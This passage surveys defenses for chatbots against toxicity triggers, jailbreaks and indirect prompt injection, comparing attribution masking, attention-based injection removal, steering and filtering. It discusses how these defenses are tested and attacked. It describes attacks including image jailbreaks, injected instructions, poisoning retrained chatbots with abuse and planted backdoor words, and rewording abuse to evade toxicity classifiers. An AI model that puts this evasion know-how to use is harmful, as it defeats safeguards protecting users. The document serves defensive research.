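The defender sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero, then lets the model reply. This raised the average response time from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

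Zhang and colleagues also prove that these scores rank tokens in nearly the same order as gradients for the attacker's entire target text would, but the proof needs strong assumptions. One is that the whole image affects later words mainly through **h**<sub>1</sub>, although later words in these models can also attend to the image directly. Another is that lengthening **h**<sub>1</sub> without changing its direction is the fastest way to make the rest of the attacker's text less likely. It isn't obvious why this should be true, and if it's false, the length of **h**<sub>1</sub> has no particular connection to the attack.

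The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof. This table gives attack success for each way the defender chooses tokens to mask, with the masking itself kept the same. UltraBreak and JPS are recent jailbreaks that steer how the reply begins.

| Test | No defense | First-token gradient | Hidden-state gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack changes the first token | not reported | 0.91% | 0.91% |
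| Attack keeps the first token | not reported | 30.91% | 24.55% |
| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The percentages in the first two rows fit a sample of 110. At that size, successes in the second row would have fallen from 34 to 27, which could easily be chance. The improvement on UltraBreak and JPS, which were tested on the full AdvBench collection of harmful requests, is too large to be chance. The hidden-state score seems to work, but only partially, because a quarter of attacks that kept the first token still succeeded.

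The defense worked well overall against attacks that alter only the image. It cut the success rate of one family of attacks on three models from between 91% and 99.6% to at most 1.64%. Attacks that also altered the text were harder to stop. The success rate of one of these, BAP, fell only from 31% to 21%, possibly because the defense masks nothing in the text.

The appendix by Zhang and colleagues shows a noticeable loss of performance in ordinary use, although they describe the loss as practically nil. On MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, one model's score fell from 62.3 to 56.8. On a test that requires finding tiny objects in large images, accuracy fell from 67.6% to 61.8%. Like Token Highlighter, the method has no gate and masks something in every input.

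### Using attention to find injected instructions

Raw attention weights don't reliably explain why a chatbot chose a particular word, but they may still be good enough to find a block of text that takes over the model. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them to remove injected instructions from long documents. It gives a helper model a deliberately bad instruction: "Do anything you are told to do in the following context." The helper reads the document and produces a single token. If the document contains an injected instruction, the attention weights from that token to the instruction should be high.

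For each document token *k*, the method averages the attention weights *a* of the *H* heads in each layer and keeps the value from the layer where the average is highest:

$$s_k = \max_{l}\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_k^{\,lh}$$

The method then smooths the scores over neighboring tokens, finds the peaks and joins those that are close together. If the highest group exceeds a threshold, the method deletes that stretch of text and repeats the process, up to five times. In documents with nothing to remove, it deleted fewer than one token on average.

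On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, PISanitizer cut the success rate of a strong handwritten attack from 66% to 1%, and that of an attack optimized with gradients from 96% to 2%. The model's answer quality on clean documents (F1 score) stayed at 0.59. Across six tasks and six attacks, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time. The helper that cleaned the documents was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the cleaned documents also protected GPT-5 and other models whose internals the defender can't inspect. Cleaning took about 1.8 seconds per document.

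When Geng and colleagues gave the helper the user's real question as the stand-in, instead of the bad instruction, the F1 score on clean documents fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The helper attended to the passages that answered the question, and the defense deleted them. The bad instruction works because a clean document contains nothing for the helper to obey.

Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, train a detector instead of designing an instruction. Their system, Rennervate, lets the protected model start its real reply and records the attention from each of the first 32 reply tokens to each input token, for every head in every layer. For LLaMA-2-7B, with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives up to 32,768 numbers per input token. A small network learns which reply tokens and heads matter and combines the numbers to predict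 whether the input token belongs to an injected instruction. The system averages these predictions over five neighboring tokens and deletes the tokens it flags.

Rennervate therefore needs the beginning of a reply, but not the whole reply. The researchers varied the number of reply tokens its detector used with Dolly, one of their five models. On a test set that was half clean and half injected, the detector classified 81% of texts correctly using one token, 93% using two and 98% using 16. PISanitizer needs only one token because its instruction forces that token to depend on the injection.

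The injected instructions succeeded 61% to 86% of the time on the five models without a defense, and at most 0.2% of the time with Rennervate. To measure whether the deletions made replies worse, Zhong and colleagues compared replies to cleaned texts with replies to the originals, where a win rate of 50% means no loss. The rates were 44% to 47% on tasks like those in the training data, but some were much lower on combinations of tasks that the detector had not seen. They fell to between 2% and 17% when the user wanted grammar corrected and the attacker had injected a different language task. Pieces of the injected material often remained, and a stray or missing word counts as an error in grammar correction.

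*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) explains a finished output, as LERG does, but uses attention instead of deletions. It splits a long document into passages and scores each by the attention it receives from the output. A simple average works poorly, partly because attention tends to concentrate on a few tokens such as periods, so AttnTrace averages only the few tokens in each passage that receive the most attention.

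The other difficulty is that when several passages would each produce the same output, they share the attention and none stands out. "Muppet" and "clown" caused the same problem for deleting one word at a time. Wang and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much attention any one of these tokens can receive. In the simplest case, where an attention head treats *m* tokens identically, the limit is 1/*m*. Their remedy, which resembles LERG's, is to score the passages in many random selections from the document and average the results. Competing passages appear together less often in these selections.

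AttnTrace found 95% of the malicious passages on HotpotQA, and 95% of the passages it picked were malicious. TracLLM, an earlier method based on removing passages, scored 80% on both measures. AttnTrace took about 10 seconds per output, while TracLLM took more than 100. AttnTrace only identifies passages, but a defender can delete them and generate the output again.

That makes it a two-stage defense, which again depends on its first-stage detector. When Geng and colleagues combined AttnTrace with existing detectors of injected text, accurate tracing could not make up for the detectors' errors. One detector flagged every clean document, so the defense deleted useful passages and the F1 score fell from 0.59 to 0.40. Another missed 87% of the attacked documents, and 56% of attacks succeeded.

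### What toxic replies would require

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adapted these methods to toxic conversation. The main obstacle is choosing a stand-in for the unwritten reply. A jailbroken model usually begins by agreeing, and a model under prompt injection follows the injected instruction, but toxic replies have no typical opening.

Token Highlighter does fit one kind of toxic reply without changes, the "Yes, totally" that agrees with a user's insult and gets past the gate of the two-stage defense. An agreeing sentence would be a sensible stand-in for the reply. But agreement is also the right response to most friendly remarks, so the defender would still need to know when agreeing is harmful.

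For replies that contain insults, a defender could score the user's words against a set of toxic sentences, like the one Wallace and colleagues used to find universal adversarial triggers. A single list of insults would probably give high scores to words like "How" that affect every reply. Subtracting the result for a list of civil replies should remove much of this effect. With *K* toxic replies *t<sub>k</sub>* and *K* civil replies *c<sub>k</sub>* of similar length, the target would be

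$$D(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\log P(t_k \mid x) - \log P(c_k \mid x)\Big]$$

and the score of each word

$$(1-\beta)\; x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} D(x)$$

This score estimates how far soft removal of the word would shift the chatbot away from the toxic replies. Unlike the length of the gradient, it is negative for words that make the chatbot more civil. It would still miss forms of abuse that are not on the list. Zhang and colleagues' score needs no list, but it responds to anything that strongly influences the reply, which in ordinary conversation is usually the topic. Their theorems also assume a tiny change to the input, but swapping one word for another is a large change.

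A method for conversation would also need a gate. The defender could set a threshold on *D*, which depends on how this particular chatbot responds. Checking the user's message for rude words would miss many triggers, because many toxic replies answer harmless messages. But toxic replies are rare, so most flagged messages could be false alarms. If one message in 100 would draw a toxic reply, and the gate caught 80% of those messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, only about one flagged message in seven would be a real trigger. Soft removal might make this many false alarms tolerable, because the chatbot still receives a weakened version of each word.

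The deletions in PISanitizer and Rennervate are harder to transfer to dialogue. An injected instruction doesn't belong in the document, so removing all of it is ideal. But a chatbot has to answer the user's message, and deleting a whole stretch of it could leave nothing to respond to. Both methods also smooth their scores over neighboring tokens, which helps with long instructions but could hide a one-word trigger like "muppet" among harmless words.

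Rennervate would also need thousands of messages with the triggers marked. Marking rude words by hand would train the detector to find rudeness, whether or not it affects the chatbot. The two-stage defense could supply better labels if a defender recorded each word whose masking turned a toxic reply into a civil one, ideally after generating several replies with and without the word to check that the change wasn't due to chance. This defense is slow, but it could run offline to produce training data for the faster detector. The toxicity classifier's errors would carry over to the detector, because the training labels depend on that classifier.

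## Keeping the conversation coherent and ordinary replies intact

Masking a word and generating again is one of several ways to deal with a toxic draft. A defender can also change the subject, discard the draft and generate another, train the chatbot on better conversations, or steer it toward civil words as it writes. All of these methods reduce abuse, but they differ in what the user receives instead of a toxic reply and in how much they disrupt conversations with users who never provoked one.

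### Changing the subject

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested the non sequitur defense on a version of BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters. A classifier checks both the user's message and the chatbot's draft. If it flags either one, the chatbot asks whether the user would like to talk about something else and proposes a topic picked at random from 1,087 safe ones, as in "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" The proposal becomes part of the conversation, so the chatbot can go on to discuss paddleboarding if the user agrees.

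A stock sentence contains nothing toxic, so abuse gets through only when the classifier misses it. On 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, human raters found 55.0% of the undefended chatbot's replies acceptable. They found 94.4% acceptable when the chatbot used a classifier that Xu and colleagues trained on similar conversations.

The test of whether people liked the defended chatbot is less informative than it looks, because most raters probably never saw one of its stock sentences. Raters read pairs of ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. They chose the defended chatbot in 47% of comparisons, close enough to half to be chance, but only 0.3% of its replies in those conversations were stock sentences.

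Xu and colleagues also replaced the replies in offensive training examples with non sequiturs, so that the chatbot would learn to change the subject without a classifier. Raters found 75.6% of its replies acceptable, compared with 87.2% when the same classifier checked each exchange. *Constructing Highly Inductive Contexts for Dialogue Safety through Controllable Reverse Generation* (2022) applies this kind of training to DialoGPT.

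### Training the chatbot to apologize

In *SaFeRDialogues* (2021), Ung, Xu and Boureau collected 7,881 conversations in which one speaker says something offensive, the other objects, and the first responds graciously. They fine-tuned BlenderBot and DialoGPT on an equal mix of these and ordinary conversations. Raters then compared the fine-tuned BlenderBot's replies to objections with stock sentences that change the subject. They judged BlenderBot's reply more likely to lead to a civil conversation 81% of the time, and more engaging 65% of the time. Changing the subject after an objection probably comes across as ignoring the person who objected.

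An apology doesn't substitute for masking, because the user has already read the insult. Ung and colleagues say they were trying only to improve how the chatbot responds to criticism, not to make it safer.

The fine-tuning did little harm to ordinary conversation. BlenderBot's perplexity on human replies rose from 11.6 to 11.8, and in 125 comparisons of free conversations, raters had no clear preference between the old and new versions. But the chatbot sometimes apologized without reason. When a user remarked that it was sexist to have denied women the vote, the chatbot apologized as though accused. In another version, the ordinary training conversations included descriptions of the speakers' personalities but the apologetic ones did not, and the chatbot apparently learned to treat a missing description as a cue to apologize. A quarter of that version's replies in ordinary conversation contained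 "sorry", and only 40% of those made sense.

### Filtering and drawing again

Si and colleagues tested two of these defenses against ToxicBuddy's harmless-looking questions. ParlAI's safety filter cut the share of questions that drew toxic replies from 6.67% to 0.80% on BlenderBot-large and from 8.27% to 2.93% on DialoGPT. Ung and colleagues' fine-tuned BlenderBot-large gave toxic replies to 2.77% of the questions. Just switching to BlenderBot-medium, a smaller chatbot trained to imitate the large one, lowered the share to 3.27%.

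The filter replaces an unsafe reply with a marker, and the developer decides what the user sees instead. Si and colleagues conclude that the filter causes a significant loss of utility, because people who asked harmless questions get no proper answer, whereas the fine-tuned chatbot always answers. The argument is reasonable, but they did not measure the loss or report how many harmless replies the filter removed. They used Perspective API to label replies as toxic, so the drop to 0.80% mainly shows that ParlAI's classifier caught most of the BlenderBot replies that Perspective API would have flagged. The two agreed less often on DialoGPT's replies.

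Drawing another reply, as Welbl and colleagues' filter did, avoids the missing answer without hiding a word or changing the topic.

Forbidding the L1 token in the new reply, instead of hiding the L2 token in the message, would probably often produce a different insult. If "idiot" were banned, the chatbot could be just as offensive in permitted words. Xu and colleagues tried a broader version of this, banning every word on a list of offensive words while the chatbot wrote. A classifier flagged 10.0% of the chatbot's replies to Reddit conversations without the bans, and 9.1% or 7.9% with them, depending on the list.

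### Steering the reply as the chatbot writes it

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, change the probability of each word before the model chooses it. They fine-tune one small language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. At each step, all three models read the text so far and give every possible next token a raw score. If the main model's scores are *z*, the non-toxic model's *z*<sup>+</sup> and the toxic model's *z*<sup>−</sup>, the new probabilities are

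$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

where softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength. This amounts to multiplying each token's probability by a ratio and rescaling so that the total is one:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

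Suppose the chatbot has written "He is an" and will continue with either "idiot", at probability 0.40, or "accountant", at 0.60. The non-toxic model gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 and "accountant" 0.98, while the toxic model gives them 0.20 and 0.80. With α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, "idiot" gets 0.40 × (0.02/0.20)² = 0.004 and "accountant" gets 0.60 × (0.98/0.80)² = 0.90. After rescaling, the probability of "idiot" falls from 40% to about 0.4%.

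The main advantage of steering over masking is that "muppet" stays in the chatbot's input, so the reply can refer to it. But steering applies to every word of every reply, including replies that would not have been toxic anyway.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with non-toxic sentence openings. Steering reduced the share of openings that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 52.0% to 12.8%. Perplexity rose from 25.5 to 32.4, though human raters found the steered text just as fluent. The method also worked on GPT-3 with access to only the 100 most likely next tokens, so a defender doesn't need full access to the chatbot.

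*CMD* reports weaker results for the same method. Its comparison uses a larger GPT-2 and a mixture of toxic and non-toxic openings:

| Method | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.1% | 41.3 |
| DExperts | 17.0% | 65.9 |
| GeDi, which also reweights each next word | 5.2% | 200.1 |
| SGEAT, which fine-tunes the model on a detoxification dataset | 22.3% | 33.0 |
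| CMD | 5.5% | 30.4 |

CMD, which trains the model to clean the context before continuing from it, did nearly as well as GeDi on toxicity, and its text had lower perplexity than the undefended model's. A preliminary experiment, closer to the attribution defense, masked the toxic parts of an opening and let the model continue. The continuations became less toxic and better in quality. This supports the idea behind masking, since a model that faithfully continues an abusive passage will tend to be abusive, and removing the abuse removes the conflict between staying coherent and avoiding toxicity.

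However, CMD chooses what to clean by how toxic the words look rather than how they affect the chatbot, so it would leave a harmless-looking trigger in place. Perspective API also helped choose CMD's training examples, which probably makes CMD's toxicity score too favorable.

### Steering inside the model

Most steering research in 2025 and 2026 alters the model's internal vectors instead of its output scores. Researchers compare the vectors the model produces for toxic and neutral text to find a direction *v* that separates them. They then add some of it to the vector *h<sub>t</sub>* at one layer as the model writes token *t*:

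$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha\,v$$

Here α sets the strength and sign, and *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for the tokens to steer and 0 for the rest.

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) tested how steering a model away from toxicity affects its replies to ordinary instructions. A small Gemma model answered AlpacaEval questions with and without steering, and two language models compared the answers. Steering every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 41.2, and the judges preferred the steered answer only 43% and 45% of the time. The paper's method, CLABS, is more likely to steer a token when the recent text has drifted toward toxicity. When CLABS steered between 20% and 80% of tokens, perplexity stayed between 22.8 and 26.5, and the judges preferred its answers 51% to 56% of the time.

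A defense can make replies less useful without making them less fluent, so perplexity alone can miss the damage. The simplest baseline added a safety instruction to the prompt. Perplexity barely changed, at 23.5, but the judges preferred the resulting answers only 42% and 46% of the time.

Most other recent studies also found drawbacks to steering every input. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), stronger steering reduced toxicity but also damaged fluency and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Adjusting the strength to each input improved this trade-off. In *GAPS* (2026), selective steering produced more fluent text than constant steering at the same level of toxicity. By contrast, the method in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) cut toxicity by up to 43% relative to an earlier method without lowering MMLU scores or worsening perplexity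 on Wikipedia text. Neither measure tests whether a chatbot still responds to what the user said.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a malicious instruction to be dismissive, steered it toward compassion, and had it talk for ten turns with a simulated user in distress. Steering every token restored the compassion, but the chatbot repeated itself more and became less coherent as the conversation went on. Steering only the tokens that fell on the wrong side of a threshold kept it coherent for all ten turns.

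The threshold could also produce false alarms. When Herbster and colleagues steered the same model toward honesty, the vectors for neutral text fell near or below the threshold, so one of the two selective methods made ordinary answers worse. The study isn't direct evidence about triggers, because the dismissiveness came from a hidden instruction rather than the user's words, but it is the only steering study covered here that tested long conversations.

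### How people rated the repaired conversations

Mehrabi and colleagues used human raters to compare their own defense with the non sequitur defense and trigger masking. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 27 conversations per defense, giving 81 ratings per defense and 243 in total. They scored the new reply's fluency and relevance, and the coherence of the whole conversation, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). They also marked whether the reply was toxic.

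The attribution defense scored highest on fluency and relevance, and most of its relevance ratings were moderate or good. The non sequitur defense scored poorly on relevance. Raters agreed moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.42 and 0.56 depending on the defense and the question.

Three people's ratings of the same conversation are correlated. If the correlation is about 0.5, which fits these kappas, 81 ratings carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. If the ratings are also spread evenly over the three options, the difference between two defenses would have a margin of error of about 0.35 points. The one-point gap between "poor" and "moderate" is therefore very unlikely to be chance, but a lead of 0.2 points could easily be.

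The fluency result is odd because a person wrote the stock sentence, so it should be at least as fluent as anything DialoGPT produces. Perhaps some topics fit the sentence awkwardly, since one of Ung and colleagues' examples is an invitation to discuss "Perfectionism (psychology)". Or raters may have marked the sentence down on fluency because it was irrelevant, in which case the two scores partly measure the same thing.

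The choice of baselines matters more than the sample size. A randomly chosen topic is irrelevant by design, so it is easy to beat on relevance. All the conversations also contained an attack. If the counts inferred earlier from the published percentages are right, 16 of the 27 attacking messages contained UAT or UAT-LM strings, which are mostly nonsense and leave little for a reply to address. The study is good evidence that people prefer a masked repair to an abrupt change of subject, but it did not compare masking with simply trying again.

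### Harmless conversations

Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how often their defense alters harmless conversations. Even a low rate adds up. If the gate wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless replies, and each error is independent, the share of harmless conversations with *n* chatbot replies that the defense alters at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With *f* at 1% and five replies, this is 4.9%. With 20 replies it is 18%.

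Xu and colleagues counted how often their defenses changed the subject during normal conversations. The table shows the formula's results for these rates, along with the study's other results for the same defenses. The last column shows how often raters preferred the defended chatbot to the undefended one.

| Classifier | Acceptable replies under attack | Stock replies in ordinary chat | Five-reply chats affected (calculated) | Preferred |
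|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older safety classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% | 22% | 55% |
| New safety classifier | 87.2% | 2.6% | 12% | 45% |
| Sensitive topics, such as politics and religion | 73.3% | 8.0% | 34% | 37% |
| New safety classifier plus sensitive topics | 92.2% | 8.0% | 34% | 50% |
| Trained on attempts to provoke chatbots | 94.4% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 47% |

The classifier trained on attempts to provoke chatbots gave more protection than any other in the table and interrupted ordinary chats least. A defender may therefore do more for ordinary users by improving the classifier than by improving the repair. In the preference figures, only the topic classifier used alone did significantly worse than no defense. Combining it with the safety classifier produced just as many stock replies without that loss, which Xu and colleagues could not explain.

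These rates are only a rough guide to the attribution defense. Xu and colleagues' classifiers also checked the user's messages, which would trigger more alarms, and some of the alarms were presumably correct. Errors also aren't independent. A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" will interrupt the same people repeatedly and leave most others alone, so fewer conversations are affected than the formula predicts, but some of them are affected worse.

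Because toxic replies are rare, most interventions could be mistakes even when the false-alarm rate is low. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 0.71% of Si and colleagues' polite messages. At that rate, if a gate had Toxic-bert's recall of 65% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about a third of its interventions would be correct.

A false alarm does more harm under some defenses than others. If the defender samples a new reply, the user gets another ordinary reply and will probably never notice. Masking may produce a reply that misses the point, and responding with a non sequitur certainly does.

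A gate limits the damage to the replies it flags. If it flags 1% of harmless replies and the repair ruins them all, the other 99% are unchanged. A defense without a gate intervenes in every exchange. Token Highlighter, for example, lowered Vicuna's AlpacaEval win rate by 7.4 percentage points. Such a defense must degrade each reply only very slightly to do less total harm than a gate with a 1% error rate. However, it doesn't depend on a gate to catch toxic replies, and its harm doesn't fall mainly on people whose vocabulary a classifier wrongly flags.

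### Losing the point of the message

Attribution tends to select words that carry meaning, because those words change the reply. Suppose a user writes "My dog died on Tuesday" and the chatbot drafts "I'm so sorry, that must hurt like hell." The gate might flag the draft for mild profanity. The defense would then select "hell" as the L1 token and most likely trace it to "died" as the L2 token. With "died" removed, the chatbot answers "My dog on Tuesday", perhaps with "Aw, what breed is he?" This reply passes the classifier, but the user would much rather have had the original.

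The damage can last beyond one reply. If the defender keeps "died" hidden to prevent toxic replies later, the chatbot will go on talking as if the dog were alive. Restoring the word lets the chatbot recover, but restoring a real trigger could provoke an insult in a later reply.

A compromise would be to generate a second reply first and mask part of the user's message only if the classifier flags that reply too. Many false alarms depend on a single phrase that appeared by chance, so the second reply would often pass and the message would stay intact. This order would suit weak triggers better than strong ones, but Mehrabi and colleagues did not test it.

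### Waiting for a reply

Because the gate checks a complete draft, users can't read a reply as the chatbot writes it. If a chatbot produces 20 tokens a second and a reply has 40, the user waits two seconds before seeing anything, whether or not the draft is toxic. If the gate flags the draft, the user also waits while the defense runs the two attribution methods, generates at least one new reply and checks again. Mehrabi and colleagues give no timings. A defender could shorten the wait by checking each sentence as the chatbot finishes it, but the user would already have read the first sentence if the second turned out to be an insult.

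Once the gate has fired, a stock sentence can be sent immediately. A defender with spare hardware can generate several replies at once and send the first that passes. Steering doesn't require a complete draft. DExperts takes two to three times as long as normal generation because it runs three models, but the user can read the reply as it is generated. With Eshraghi and colleagues' method, deciding whether to steer a token takes about a millionth of the computation needed to generate it.

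### What a fair test would measure

The existing studies use different chatbots, different messages and different definitions of success, so they can't be combined into a ranking. A fair comparison would run every defense on the same chatbot and report at least these measurements:

- The share of harmless replies each defense alters, using conversations that include grief, illness, identity, politics and people quoting insults they have received. A test with no false alarms in 300 replies would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%, so the sample should run to thousands.
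- The same share for different groups of users, since an average can hide a classifier that interrupts one group constantly.
- Human preference between the original and altered versions of each harmless reply, with the raters unaware of which is which.
- The toxicity that remains after each defense, according to people or a classifier that played no part in the defense.
- The relevance of each repaired reply to the message the user actually sent. The comparison should include drawing again without a mask and masking a random word. With three raters per conversation and the same assumptions as before, detecting a difference of 0.2 points four times out of five would take about 175 conversations per defense, compared with Mehrabi and colleagues' 27.
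- Coherence, repetition and new insults over the next several turns, with the defense still running.
- The time until the user sees the first word and the time until the reply is complete, reported separately for flagged and unflagged replies.

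## Testing against attackers who know the defense

Mehrabi and colleagues reported no adaptive attack on their defense, meaning an attack designed to defeat it by someone who knows how it works. The attacks in their experiments targeted an undefended DialoGPT.

In one experiment, the researchers changed which toxicity classifiers the attacker used to choose its messages, and in another they typed the attacks themselves. Both experiments test whether the defense transfers to attacks other than the ones it was first tried on. But no attacker saw a defended reply, worked out why the attack had failed and tried something else.

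Hu and colleagues, citing Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), describe adaptive attacks as a common way to test a defense when the attacker knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr's team broke 13 published defenses, mostly for image classifiers, even though the defenders had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. Testing with a fixed set of attacks only shows how a defense would have done against past attackers, while future attackers can read about the defense before they attack.

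Keeping the defense secret wouldn't help much. DialoGPT, Toxic-bert, LERG and the library that finds the L1 token are all free to download. Toxic-bert runs at its default threshold, and Mehrabi and colleagues published their code. An attacker could run the whole defense on a home computer and send only the messages that get past it.

### Why the gate is the best target

Masking can only repair replies that the gate flags. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot's draft is toxic, *r* the share of toxic replies that the gate catches, and *f* the share of repaired replies that are still toxic. The probability that the user sees a toxic reply is

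$$p(1-r) + p\,r\,f$$

The first term is the abuse that the gate misses, and no improvement in attribution or masking can reduce it.

The table compares what an attacker gains by defeating different parts of the defense. It assumes that a message makes the chatbot write an insult 40% of the time and that the gate catches 65% of insults (Toxic-bert's recall on Si and colleagues' sentences). It also assumes that the gate never flags a harmless reply and that the loop can run for any number of rounds.

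| What the attacker manages to do | Chance that the user sees an insult |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and every repair works | 14% |
| Make the masks useless | 19% |
| Cut the gate's recall to 20% | 32% |
| Both | 35% |

Defeating the masks gains the attacker only five percentage points, because the gate still rejects most of the insults and the chatbot tries again. Evading the gate gains 18 points, so a sensible attacker would start with the toxicity classifier. There is some direct evidence on how well this works for chatbots.

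### Rewording abuse to get past a classifier

Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues (2023), in *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, studied chatbots whose developers periodically retrain them on recent conversations with users. Attackers can pose as users and fill those conversations with abuse for the chatbot to learn. Microsoft's Tay was designed to learn from users this way, and the company quickly removed it from Twitter after users taught it to be offensive.

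The researchers attacked two chatbots, a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot and a 140-million-parameter model that they built from BART, a general-purpose text generator. Other chatbots played the ordinary users. In the tests of defenses, an automated agent put abuse into 30% of the conversations. After retraining each chatbot, the researchers sent it 1,000 toxic and 1,000 harmless conversation openings. They repeated the whole procedure five times.

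The defenses compared all depended on a toxicity classifier. One removed toxic examples before retraining. Another did the same, but also generated 20 candidates for each reply and discarded any that the classifier flagged. If it flagged all 20, the chatbot sent the one with the lowest toxicity score. A third kept the toxic examples but labeled them, so that the chatbot could learn the difference and developers could later request non-toxic replies.

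The adaptive attacker ran the abuse through off-the-shelf software that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier no longer labels the text toxic. The attacker had no access to the defender's classifier, so it used a public one from Unitary, the company that makes Toxic-bert. The table shows how often toxic openings drew toxic replies.

| Defense | BART, original abuse | BART, reworded | BlenderBot, original abuse | BlenderBot, reworded |
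|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 40.06% | 33.78% |
| Filter before retraining | 5.86% | 36.72% | 2.22% | 15.84% |
| The same, using Perspective API | 10.86% | 31.00% | 10.80% | 13.14% |
| Filter before retraining and at reply time | 5.42% | 18.24% | 1.02% | 13.68% |
| Labels on toxic and clean examples | 6.62% | 33.52% | 2.06% | 16.44% |

Rewording made the attack only slightly weaker against an undefended chatbot and much stronger against most of the defenses. The fourth row is the most relevant to the two-stage attribution defense because it includes a check on the reply. On the BART chatbot, adding that check to the training filter halved the toxicity from reworded abuse, from 36.72% to 18.24%. On BlenderBot, it lowered the rate only from 15.84% to 13.68%, although the chatbot had 20 chances to produce a reply that passed. The chatbot had apparently learned to write abuse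 that the classifier didn't recognize.

These increases are probably somewhat exaggerated. For the original abuse, Weeks and colleagues seem to have used the same classifier as both the filter and the judge, so the count would leave out any toxic reply that the filter missed. For the reworded abuse, they retrained the judge on reworded examples, so it detected more of the toxic replies that the filter had missed. The rows for Perspective API avoid this problem because the filter and judge are different. There, rewording almost tripled the rate on the BART chatbot but raised it by only 2.3 percentage points on BlenderBot. The attack clearly worked on BART, but the size of its effect on BlenderBot is uncertain.

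Toxic replies to harmless openings were much rarer. With filters both before retraining and at reply time, rewording raised their rate from zero to 1.70% on the BART chatbot and from 0.12% to 0.98% on BlenderBot.

Weeks and colleagues also tried planting a backdoor, which makes the chatbot reply toxically whenever a chosen word appears. With both filters running, rewording raised the backdoor's success on the BART chatbot from zero to 13.38%. When the attacker used more repetitive abuse on the same chatbot, success reached only 0.08%, and on BlenderBot it stayed below 0.2%. Only 16.5% of the reworded examples in the BlenderBot attack fooled the defender's classifier, because the attacker had practiced on a different one.

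An attacker can also evade a classifier by choosing a kind of abuse it wasn't trained on, which requires no rewording. When Weeks and colleagues trained a filter only on insults, it caught 70% of the attacker's toxic text for the BART chatbot and 60% for BlenderBot, down from about 96%.

### From poisoned chatbots to triggers

An attacker who uses triggers has less control over the chatbot's wording than one who poisons the training data. A poisoner writes the abusive text that the chatbot learns to imitate. With a trigger, the attacker writes only the user's message. The chatbot generates the insulting reply, so software that swaps synonyms can't edit it.

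The attacker can still search for messages that draw toxic replies the gate misses. There may be many of them, since Toxic-bert probably missed more than half of the toxic replies to Mehrabi and colleagues' main attacks, even though nobody was trying to evade it. An attacker who kept only the messages behind the missed replies would already have an attack that the defense does not stop.

An attacker can also practice on the actual gate used in Mehrabi and colleagues' defense, whereas Weeks and colleagues' poisoner had to practice on a substitute and hope that the results would carry over to a hidden classifier. A defender could use a private classifier instead, but the experiments on the BART chatbot show that practicing on a substitute can be enough.

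Attribution could work well against a planted backdoor. A single ordinary-looking word causes the abuse, so a filter that looks for rude words in the user's message would miss it. The gate would still have to detect the abuse first, but LERG should then give the word a high score, and masking it should make the chatbot behave normally again. Weeks and colleagues did not test an attribution defense, but their setup would be a natural place to try one.

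How much an adaptive attacker matters depends on where people use the chatbot. Weeks and colleagues point out that it is unclear how an attacker's message in a private conversation harms anyone else. In a public forum, where several people talk with the same chatbot, an attacker can provoke an insult that everyone reads. An attacker could also publish the reply to embarrass the company, or persuade other people to paste in the message. For a private chatbot whose users encounter triggers only by accident, the existing tests are closer to the real risk.

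### Misleading the attribution methods

Manipulating a model or its input can greatly change the explanation of the model's output. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) made changes to images that were too small for people to notice. The classifier gave the same label, but the explanation pointed to different parts of the image. The attack worked on several explanation methods, including integrated gradients.

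Other researchers manipulated the model instead. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a language model with a second network that barely affected its predictions but dominated its gradients, so gradient methods highlighted whatever words the attacker wanted. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) targeted methods that explain a model by altering its input. They built a discriminatory classifier that detected altered inputs and behaved fairly on them, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination. LERG also alters the input, so the same attack could in principle work on it.

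Most of these attacks are hard to use against the two-stage defense. An ordinary user controls neither the chatbot nor Toxic-bert, so manipulating either model would require poisoned training data or a tampered download. The attacker also can't edit the text analyzed with integrated gradients, because the chatbot writes it.

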